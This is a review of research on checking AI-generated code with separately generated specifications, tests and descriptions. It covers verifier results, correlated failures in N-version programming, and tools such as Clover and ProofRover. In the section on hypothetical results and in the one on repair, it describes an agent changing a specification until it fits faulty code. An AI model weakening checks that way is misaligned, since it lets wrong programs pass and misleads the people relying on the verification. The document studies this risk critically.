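| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% |

If a generator gets nine programs in ten right, then at these rates, keeping only the programs that pass would reduce the share of wrong ones from 10% to about 7% with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, and to about 2% with GPT-5.5's. But using GPT-5.5's specifications would also discard three quarters of the correct programs.

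Wrong programs passed much more often when they were simple. Of the 72 wrong programs without branches or loops, 29 passed with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications and nine with GPT-5.5's. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier rejected all 307 wrong programs with nested loops, but it also rejected 167 of the 172 correct ones.

### Working out the requirement first

Wang and colleagues tested RULER, a method meant to keep the code from biasing the specification. The model first derives the expected preconditions and postconditions from the problem text alone. It then receives the program and writes the full specification.

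This step made almost no difference on the wrong programs. Across the three models, the number of correct specifications rose from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. The number of correct programs that passed fell from 277 to 248, out of 1,500.

A second version allowed up to three rounds of repair, in which the model received the verifier's output and another model judged whether to continue. The judge could end the repair even when verification had failed, if it rated the specification as matching the requirement. The second version raised the number of correct specifications for wrong programs to 799 (29.5%) and the number of correct programs that passed to 364 (24.3%).

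Most of the gain on wrong programs seems to have come from fixing syntax. For GPT-5.4-mini, the number of valid specifications rose from 490 to 676, but the share of those that were correct fell from 45% to 43%. The share also fell for the other two models. GPT-5.5's number of correct specifications peaked after the first round. Wang and colleagues suspect that further repair can make a specification fit the faulty code more closely, since a failed proof doesn't show whether the specification or the code is wrong.

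They also compared formal specifications with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes the program's state at each step in ordinary language, then decides whether the program meets the requirement. The comparison used 200 correct programs and 357 wrong ones. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong programs rejected, was 0.91. It was 0.77 with DeepSeek and 0.70 with GPT-5.4-mini.

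The formal method's reported balanced accuracy was at most 0.31, far below the 0.5 that guessing would give. This appears to be mainly due to how the researchers counted. Their figures imply that they treated a wrong program as accepted, even if the verifier had rejected it, unless its specification was in the correct class. If only programs that passed the verifier count as accepted, the rates in the table above give a balanced accuracy of 0.61 for GPT-5.5, 0.54 for DeepSeek and 0.53 for GPT-5.4-mini.

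HoarePrompt is much better than the verifier at telling correct programs from wrong ones, mostly because the verifier can prove so few of the correct ones. But HoarePrompt relies on a model's judgment rather than a proof, and a model that misread the task the same way the generator did would presumably approve the code.

### Specifications written without the code

A model that writes a specification without seeing the program can't copy the program's bugs into it. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well agents write specifications this way, using 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. An agent received the problem statement, fixed input and output types, and three test cases that the specification should accept. It then wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust. It could run Verus and revise its work within a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes.

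Hidden tests then checked whether the specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Each problem had about 230 tests on average. Most of the cases that the specification should reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. A specification counted as faithful only if it passed every test.

| | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
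|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The columns differ because some specifications were unsound. Of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they shouldn't. In one problem, the task is to choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the lowest ratio of squared perimeter to area. Some specifications accepted rectangles that didn't have the lowest ratio, so a program that returned one could have passed verification. For the three open models at the bottom of the table, many of the failures were specifications that didn't compile.

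Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly and where each input had a single right output. The model still wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them, so most of the errors were probably slips in translating the requirements into formal logic rather than misreadings of the problem. The model was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but had failed a test.

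The scores in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* are much lower, but they partly measure whether a model could prove that the specifications accept correct examples. Yang, Li and colleagues asked six models to specify the 164 HumanEval exercises in Rocq, a tool for writing machine-checked proofs. The models saw a correct program as well as the description. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then had to prove that each specification accepted the correct examples, of which there were about 756 per exercise on average. The specification also had to reject ten wrong outputs from deliberately altered programs. Success rates ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

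With the same prover, specifications written by experts passed all the correct examples only 30.5% of the time, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad specification. Every model-written specification that passed the correct examples also passed the check on the wrong outputs. The Codeforces study found many unsound specifications, but its problems are harder than the HumanEval exercises, and hacks that people designed are probably a stronger test than outputs from mechanically altered programs.

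*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, by Ye, Yang and colleagues, presents VeriSpecGen, a tool designed to catch unsound specifications by linking each part to the requirement it came from. A model first splits the request into requirements small enough to test one at a time. It then writes tests for each, including wrong outputs that the specification should reject. When a test fails, the tool identifies the requirement behind it, and the model repairs only the affected clause.

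In one example, the task is to find the most frequent element in a list. The list must not be empty, no element may occur more often than the result, and a rule settles ties. The first specification accepted 2 as the answer for the list 1, 2, although the tie rule requires 1. The failed test pointed to that rule, and the model added the missing condition.

On VERINA, a benchmark for specifications in the proof language Lean, this method raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%. Ye and colleagues then removed parts of it to find out which ones mattered:

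| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Repair based on the model's own judgement | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Repair based on tests, without splitting the request | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without its final round of adversarial tests | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

For the weaker model, repair made the specifications worse unless the tool could identify the requirement involved. Tracing failures to requirements is therefore useful, but it doesn't make the check independent, because a language model wrote the program that produced the expected test outputs in these experiments. If that program broke ties the wrong way, the expected outputs for ties would be wrong, and the tool would change a correct clause to match them.

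### Tests by the code's own generator

A test is a small specification that covers one case. Even when a model writes tests from the requirement alone, and so can't copy faults from the code, the tests can favour programs that contain the model's own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites without seeing any code, then ran the suites on a correct human program and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request. Fable 5's suites passed the correct program 56% of the time but failed only 13% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.6's suites passed the correct program 30% of the time and failed 51% of the wrong ones. Both models' suites therefore accepted wrong programs more often than the correct one, as one would expect if the tests and the code shared misreadings of the request. GLM-5.2's suites failed 84% of the wrong programs but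 also rejected the correct one more than half the time. The exact rates are very uncertain, because the wrong programs came from only 7 to 20 repositories per model, and the interval for Fable 5's 13% runs from 1% to 29%.

Other evidence suggests that incomplete testing is a bigger problem than misreading. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests for 165 applications from their specifications alone. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, meaning that a reference program passed them, and programs written by the same agents passed up to 93% of the reference tests. But the best agent's tests caught only 55% of the errors deliberately added to the code, and those of four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. A likely explanation, given in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), is that even an agent that understands the requirement tests only the behaviour it had in mind. Hiding the code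 from models does seem to help them avoid copying its bugs. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write expected results for ten real Java bugs from the requirement alone, and these results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the buggy code.

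## Do separately generated programs and specifications fail together?

Even a model that writes a specification without seeing the code may misread the requirement the same way the code's author did. Software engineers have studied a related problem since the late 1970s by having several people write the same program separately. In the best-known experiment, the programs failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance. When researchers repeated it with coding agents in 2026, the programs failed together nearly four times as often as expected by chance. There is much less evidence on separately generated specifications, so conclusions about them rest largely on the evidence from programs.

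### Several versions and a vote

In N-version programming, N people or teams write the same program from one requirements document without consulting each other. All N versions run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

Suppose there are three versions and each fails on 1% of inputs. If the failures are independent, so that one version's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that at least two fail together is

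3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The vote would then be wrong about a thirtieth as often as a single version. But if all three versions contain the same bug and no others, the vote is wrong exactly as often as a single version. The value of voting therefore depends on how often two or more versions fail on the same input, which is called a coincident failure.

Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that interest in the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. People have started to experiment with it again now that models have made extra versions cheap.

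### Twenty-seven launch programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each version reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It returns 241 values, including intermediate results.

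Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same bugs from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 values wrong.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. Given how often each version failed on its own, independence would have produced only about 126 coincident failures. (The paper doesn't state this expected number, but its test statistic, z = 100.51, implies it.)

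A shared university doesn't explain the excess, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson don't blame the requirements document either, because they had already corrected it after problems in an earlier experiment. Some programmers understood the request but got the mathematics wrong. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives one.

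Voting still made failures much rarer. According to figures that Knight and Leveson published later, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average three-version vote on 0.004%. But the individual failure counts imply that the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs if the versions had failed independently. The actual rate was more than thirty times as high.

### The dispute over the experiment

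The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped introduce N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), his team produced six versions in six languages and found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their own programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the six-language study counted identical faults but didn't test whether failures coincided. In their experiment, many of the faults that caused coincident failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts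 of the program.

A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, then tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one at UCLA. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, concluded, as Knight and Leveson had, that the failures weren't independent.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. If two of three versions are wrong in different ways, no wrong answer has a majority, so he argued that the system hasn't produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. Otherwise one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it stop every time.

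The evidence supports Knight and Leveson's only conclusion, their claim about independence. Their critics may still have been right that a better process would reduce coincident failures, but neither side had run the controlled comparison needed to show it. The question would be especially hard to settle for the most critical systems. Aviation authorities, for example, want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability, but no agreement on by how much.

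### Why working separately isn't enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version fails on input x. Pick two of these people at random. Because they work separately, the chance that both of their versions fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives

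P(both fail) = average of θ(x)²

The variance of any quantity is the average of its squares minus the square of its average, so this is the same as

P(both fail) = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term is the chance of joint failure if versions failed independently, since the average of θ(x) is the chance that a single version fails. The second term is the excess, which is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. That is unlikely for any real program.

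Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, the chance of two versions failing together would be 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual chance is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher, because if one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, and a second version has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

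In this example a vote among three versions is no better than a single version. On an input with difficulty θ, at least two of the three fail with probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³

For θ = 0.5 this equals 0.5, so the vote also fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Voting lowers the failure rate on inputs where fewer than half of the versions fail and raises it where more than half fail. For example, it lowers a failure rate of θ = 0.2 to about 0.10 and raises one of θ = 0.8 to about 0.90.

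### Forcing the versions to differ

If people who work in the same way find the same inputs hard, one remedy is to have them work in different ways, which engineers call forced diversity. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods and shows that such diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure.

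Let θ_A(x) be the difficulty of input x for people using method A, and θ_B(x) its difficulty for those using method B. By the same reasoning as before, one version of each kind will fail together with probability

average of θ_A(x)θ_B(x) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose half of the A versions fail on one set of inputs and half of the B versions fail on a completely different set. One A and one B will then never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

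On average, a mixed pair is at least as good as an unmixed one, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so the average of θ_Aθ_B can't exceed the average of ½(θ_A² + θ_B²). But pairing a strong program with a weak but different one can still be worse than using two versions from the better method.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same requirements document. It asked for one program from each of 69 combinations of five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

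On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. On average, a single version failed on 387.44 inputs and a three-version vote failed on 130.99. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The reduction is real, but the averages hide where it came from. One version alone failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others put together. From the paper's counts one can also work out that 18 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, 16 of them on no others. Separating those 419 inputs from the rest gives the following averages:

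| | Failures per single version | Failures per three-version vote |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost all the failures that versions made on their own, but only a sixth of the shared ones. Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict this, since 18 of the 48 versions failed on the shared inputs, and voting does little when the fraction of versions that fail on an input is that close to one half.

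The shared failures came mainly from two of the 15 conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, so the program reports that the points don't fit when they do. This error appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agent systems.

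Ron and colleagues conclude that the faults can be repeatedly traced to weaknesses in the requirements document. Their fault analysis only partly supports this. They identify a real ambiguity in two conditions about angles, where two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. The circle mistake and several smaller ones were the agents' own errors in geometry. A clearer document might still have prevented the circle mistake by warning about the special case.

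Acceptance tests are unlikely to catch a fault like this. It shows up on 419 inputs in a million, so a program with no other fault had about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The experiment used a single small problem and one program per combination, so another run could give quite different counts. The 1986 paper prints its requirements document in an appendix, so the models may have seen it in training.

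### Twelve models on contest problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more problems. They gave 224 programming-contest tasks to twelve models, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt, and generated five programs for each combination. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, a filter similar to the acceptance tests in the earlier experiments.

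For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if the failures were independent. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the expected number is F₁F₂/T. Significantly more shared failures than this occurred in 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and in 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much voting achieved. They counted a vote as reliable on a problem only if the majority passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. They then divided the gain by the one that independent failures would have allowed:

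| Share of the possible gain achieved | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model makes the most difference. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of any pair, achieving 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself and 0.97 in its most reliable pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini. As in the mathematics of forced diversity, adding a different model does not guarantee better reliability if that model is weaker.

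The calculation of the possible gain assumes that all the tests within a group are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result means that unequal difficulty alone would make voting fall short of that gain, even if the models had nothing particular in common. The 0.43 therefore shows how much of the theoretical benefit voting delivers in practice, but not how much of the shortfall comes from unequal difficulty and how much from similarities between the models. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that equal difficulty is a simplification. They also left out the largest models, so current models might make fewer errors or share them to a different degree.

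They manually inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that two programs can fail on different inputs for the same reason. In one task, programs had to determine whether equal values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 partly correct programs made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values were, even though the programs failed in 16 different patterns. Comparing outputs may catch such programs on the inputs where they differ, but it will accept them where the shared mistake leads to the same wrong answer.

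### Voting and error detection

To produce the right answer while the system is running, a vote needs a majority of correct versions on each input. A system that only has to detect errors needs only two versions and can stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

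Comparing two versions can reveal an error even when both are wrong, as long as their answers differ. Joseph's definition of failure suits error detection, while Knight and Leveson's suits a system that has to keep working.

On the 419 shared inputs in Ron and colleagues' experiment, a randomly chosen version was wrong 37.5% of the time and a vote among three was wrong 31% of the time. Two randomly chosen versions were both wrong 14% of the time, so comparing them would have missed an error in at most 14% of cases. The disadvantage of comparing versions is that the two would have disagreed 48% of the time, and one of them was right in each of those cases.

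Rejecting a program before anyone runs it does little harm compared with stopping an aircraft's control system, so a type checker or verifier can raise an alarm whenever the code and the specification disagree. For this to work, the specification must be wrong in different places from the code, but it can be too unreliable to be worth a vote. After an alarm, somebody still has to find out which of the two is wrong.

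### A specification as one more version

A separately generated specification can replace the second program in such a pair. Proving that the first program meets the specification is more thorough than running two programs side by side, because a proof has to cover every permitted input. But a weak specification may allow several answers, some of them wrong, whereas a second program gives only one.

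Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning carries over if one averages over requirements instead of inputs. Some requirements are easy to misread, such as "charge the customer for the order" when nobody has mentioned the unit. Let θ now be the share of generators that misread a given requirement in a particular way. The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that generators misread 10% of requirements on average when they write code, and consider two ways in which this could come about:

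- One requirement in eight is so misleading that 80% of generators misread it in the same way, and nobody misreads the rest. A specification then repeats the code's misreading in 80% of cases, so 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of all programs are wrong and pass.
- Every requirement has the same 10% chance of the same misreading. A specification then repeats the code's misreading in 10% of cases, so 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of all programs are wrong and pass.

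The generators are equally accurate in both cases, but the first lets through eight times as many wrong programs. If the specifications contain no other errors and the verifier settles every case, 1,000 programs would divide as follows:

| Hypothetical results for 1,000 programs | Misreading repeated in 80% of cases | Misreading repeated in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program, passes | 80 | 10 |
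| Wrong program, rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Correct program, passes | 880 | 810 |
| Correct program, rejected | 20 | 90 |

The less useful check looks better to someone who sees only the verifier's output, because it rejects 40 programs and the other rejects 180. A low rate of conflict can mean that the code is good or that the specification repeats the code's mistakes. In both columns, half of the rejected programs are correct, so the specification is at fault as often as the code. An agent that resolved every conflict by changing the specification to fit the code would pass all 100 wrong programs.

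The repetition rate is probably lower for slips than for misreadings. Writing a postcondition for a sorting method is a different task from writing the sorting code, so the two offer different opportunities for slips, which is a kind of forced diversity. But both tasks start with reading the request, and an ambiguity there can cause the same misreading in both. Writing the specification with the code in view would probably raise the rate further, because errors in the code can carry over into the specification.

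Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that using a second model would lower the repetition rate more than changing the language or prompt. They compared programs with other programs, so the size of the effect may differ for specifications.

### Evidence on separately written specifications

In the experiments described above, every programmer or agent received the same requirements document. The experiments measured how often separate authors made the same mistakes in turning that document into code, but not how often a specification contained those mistakes too.

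Knight and Leveson mention two earlier projects that used separate specifications. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language and compared them mathematically, which exposed faults in the specifications before anyone wrote the programs. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person wrote them all. Knight and Leveson call that independence "syntactic only", since the writer's misunderstanding could enter all three. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults in the resulting programs. On their test inputs, which may have been unusually difficult, the average version failed 27% of the time and the average three-version vote failed 20% of the time.

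The nearest evidence for models comes from two studies in the previous section. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, models wrote tests without seeing the code, and between 16% and 87% of a model's own wrong programs passed its tests, depending on the model. That range is about as wide as the gap between the two hypothetical cases. These rates are upper limits on how often a model repeated its misreading in the tests, because a test suite can also miss a bug by not covering it.

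The Codeforces study by Agarwal and colleagues gives a more encouraging figure. GPT-5.3-Codex specified 187 problems wrongly and wrote a wrong program for only 34 of them, or 18%. Even in those 34, the program and the specification may have been wrong in different ways. However, 18% is the share of wrong specifications that came with a wrong program, while the calculation above requires the share of wrong programs that come with a matching wrong specification. Finding that share would also require knowing how many wrong programs the model wrote for the problems it specified correctly. Contest problems are also far more precise than a shop owner's request, which leaves less room for the misreadings that a separate specification is most likely to repeat.

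## Can comparing code, specification and description stand in for an independent check?

A model that has written a program and its specification can also describe the program in English. Several research groups compare the three texts and treat agreement as evidence that the program is correct. In the best-known test, which used short textbook programs, this method rejected every wrong example. But the researchers had created those examples by altering one or two of the three texts, so at least one text was still right. If the generator misreads the request and repeats the mistake in all three texts, they will agree and the comparison will not detect the error.

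### Why agreement is evidence

A program can usually be wrong in many ways, so two texts with unrelated mistakes will seldom agree. As a hypothetical example, suppose a generator misreads 5% of requests and repeats each misreading in both the code and the specification. Suppose it also makes slips in 20% of its programs and, independently, in 20% of its specifications, and that when both contain slips, the slips match 5% of the time.

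Before any check, 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24% of the programs are wrong. The code and specification agree if neither contains a slip (0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64) or if both do and the slips match (0.20 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.002). The share of agreeing programs that are correct is therefore

0.95 × 0.64 / 0.642 ≈ 94.7%

The check cuts the share of wrong programs from 24% to about 5.3%. Nearly all the remaining errors are misreadings. Comparing a third text would remove most of the leftover slips, but if that text repeated the misreadings, at least 5% of programs would still be wrong.

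### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares three texts for each program: the code, its preconditions and postconditions in Dafny, and a docstring, a short description in ordinary language. Stanford AI Lab's blog post on *Clover* says the method reduces correctness checking to "the more accessible problem of consistency checking".

One of Clover's six checks is Dafny's usual proof that the code satisfies its specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 regenerates one text from another, and Clover compares the result with the original:

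| GPT-4 reads | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares the new text with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Code | Runs both programs on five inputs |
| Docstring | Code | Runs both programs on five inputs |
| Docstring | Specification | Dafny tries to prove them equivalent |
| Specification | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether they mean the same |
| Code | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether they mean the same |

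Turning a formal specification back into ordinary language, as in the fourth row, is called back-translation.

One of the programs returns the largest number in a list. GPT-4 used the docstring to write a specification requiring the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element. Dafny proved this equivalent to the original specification. If the original had not required the result to be in the list, a program could have returned any sufficiently large number. Dafny would still have accepted the code, but the equivalence proof would have failed and exposed the weak specification.

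Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 short, textbook-level programs that they wrote by hand. With one attempt at each check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs. With ten attempts at each check, only one of which had to succeed, it accepted 52, or 87%. Most of the failures came from GPT-4 writing invalid Dafny, so Clover would probably accept more with a current model.

Each program also had four incorrect variants. One had an altered docstring, another had a weakened specification, and a third had a weaker docstring and specification. In the fourth, the code and specification were wrong in the same way. All 240 passed Dafny's proof, but Clover rejected every one, even with ten attempts at each check.

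No single check was enough. GPT-4 judged English texts leniently and often overlooked missing or added information. With ten attempts, back-translation alone exposed only 13 of the 60 weakened specifications. The formal comparison of specifications exposed all 60.

The most relevant result for self-written specifications comes from a smaller experiment in which GPT-4 wrote both the code and the specification from each docstring, twenty times per program. It produced at least one correct answer for 41 of the 60 programs. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of these and never accepted a wrong one. This is better evidence than the altered examples because the errors were GPT-4's own. But the docstrings were precise enough to determine a single output for every input, so GPT-4 had little room to misread them.

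Clover also found errors in programs other researchers had written. Of 50 Dafny programs in an outside dataset, 33 were within its scope. Clover rejected nine of these, and six of those were faulty. In one faulty program, the docstring allowed an empty array, but the specification ruled it out.

### When all three are wrong

Sun and colleagues listed the ways they could alter the code, specification and description, but left out the case in which all three change. They reasoned that such an example would be either nonsense or a correct program for a different task. A misread request produces the second kind of example. The code that charges euros would be correct for a shop that stores its amounts in euros.

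The Clover paper concedes in an appendix that if the docstring, specification and code all miss the same edge case, Clover can't detect the error. The paper argues that models trained on a vast amount of human writing should understand a description much as people do. It expects such errors to be rare and reports none in its experiments, but adds that Clover may eventually need human steps as well. The argument is plausible for "return the largest number in a list", but less convincing for a short business request or for tasks like the missile program, where many separately generated versions made the same geometrical mistake.

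Their mathematical argument for the method has the same limit. Consider a check that regenerates one text from another, and suppose the original pair is inconsistent by a human expert's reading. Let c₀ be the chance that the model's usual reconstruction matches the second text anyway. In simplified notation, they show that

P(the check accepts an inconsistent pair) ≤ c₀ + (1 − c₀)ε

where ε is small if the model rarely departs from its usual answer. They then assume that c₀ is close to zero. But c₀ includes the cases in which the model shares the misreading, so the argument assumes that shared misreadings are rare and doesn't show it.

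This also explains why the altered examples were relatively easy to catch. Regeneration tends to produce the model's usual answer, which usually differs from a deliberately altered text. But the model will often regenerate mistakes it often makes, so the comparison can miss them.

Allowing more attempts makes this worse. If a model assumed euros in only three of ten readings, at least one of ten attempts would match the faulty specification 97% of the time. The seven readings that disagreed would have been a useful sign that the request was ambiguous, but a rule that needs only one success ignores them. (The checks also tend to pass or fail together. With one attempt each, 75% of the correct programs passed all six, compared with the 59% that Sun and colleagues would expect if the checks were independent.)

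Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, are more cautious about what agreement means. (Barrett also worked on Clover.) They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. A separate language model scored how far each back-translation drifted in meaning from the original rule, and rules that failed the solver's check drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the meaning was preserved. But a wrong formula can also survive every further translation, so they call agreement "necessary but not sufficient".

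### Repairing until the texts agree

When the code and specification disagree, a tool can change either one. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofRover, which repairs both together. ProofRover first collects the facts that the code and specification both support and tries to preserve them. It then prompts a model to change the disputed facts, starting with the one that conflicts with the most agreed facts.

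Their main example is a Dafny method that finds the position of the first odd number in a list. The code returns −1 if there isn't one, but the specification claims that the result always points to an odd number. ProofRover makes that claim conditional:

```dafny
ensures arr[odd] % 2 != 0                              // before
ensures 0 <= odd < arr.Length ==> arr[odd] % 2 != 0    // after
```

The new line applies only if the result is a valid position in the list. ProofRover adds the same condition to the other postcondition, which requires all earlier numbers to be even. The original specification was too strict. The repaired one fits the code, but it is so weak that it would also fit a method that returned −1 for every list.

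Mirchev and colleagues point out that replacing both postconditions with `ensures true`, which allows anything, would also make verification succeed. To prevent this, they use tests that the user has marked as trusted. A test requiring a valid position for the list 2, 3, 4 rules out the empty specification. Another, requiring −1 for the list 2, 2, 4, leads ProofRover to add the missing rule for lists without odd numbers. The direction of the repair depends on the trusted test, so if that test instead required minus the length of the list, ProofRover would change both the specification and the code to match it.

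ProofRover was evaluated with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 60 programs that didn't satisfy their specifications. Depending on the model and its randomness setting, ProofRover brought 22 to 31 of them into agreement. Simply asking the model to fix the errors did so for 11 to 14.

They measured the strength of the postconditions by altering correct outputs and counting how many the postconditions rejected. Repairing the code and specification together raised the average share rejected only from 48% to 51%. This is some evidence that repair doesn't usually weaken specifications, although the share fell in two of the six settings. In a separate set of programs, also making the code and specification agree with tests raised the average from 27% to 88%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the tests, which added information from outside the code and specification.

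Mirchev and colleagues say that agreement among the texts "does not provide absolute guarantees but enhances trust". That is fair when the texts agree before any repair. If a tool keeps changing them until they agree, the final agreement partly reflects the number of attempts. A user who sees only the repaired version never learns of the original conflict, which showed that at least one text was wrong.

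A tool can instead preserve the conflict between code and description. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, present Monty, which turns English statements about Java code into runnable checks. Many such tools choose the translation that the code satisfies, but Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the code satisfies the statement when the purpose is to validate AI-written code. Monty runs the code on generated tests and keeps two candidates, the most faithful translation that the code passes and the most faithful one that it fails. If both seem plausible, it asks the user about a case that distinguishes them.

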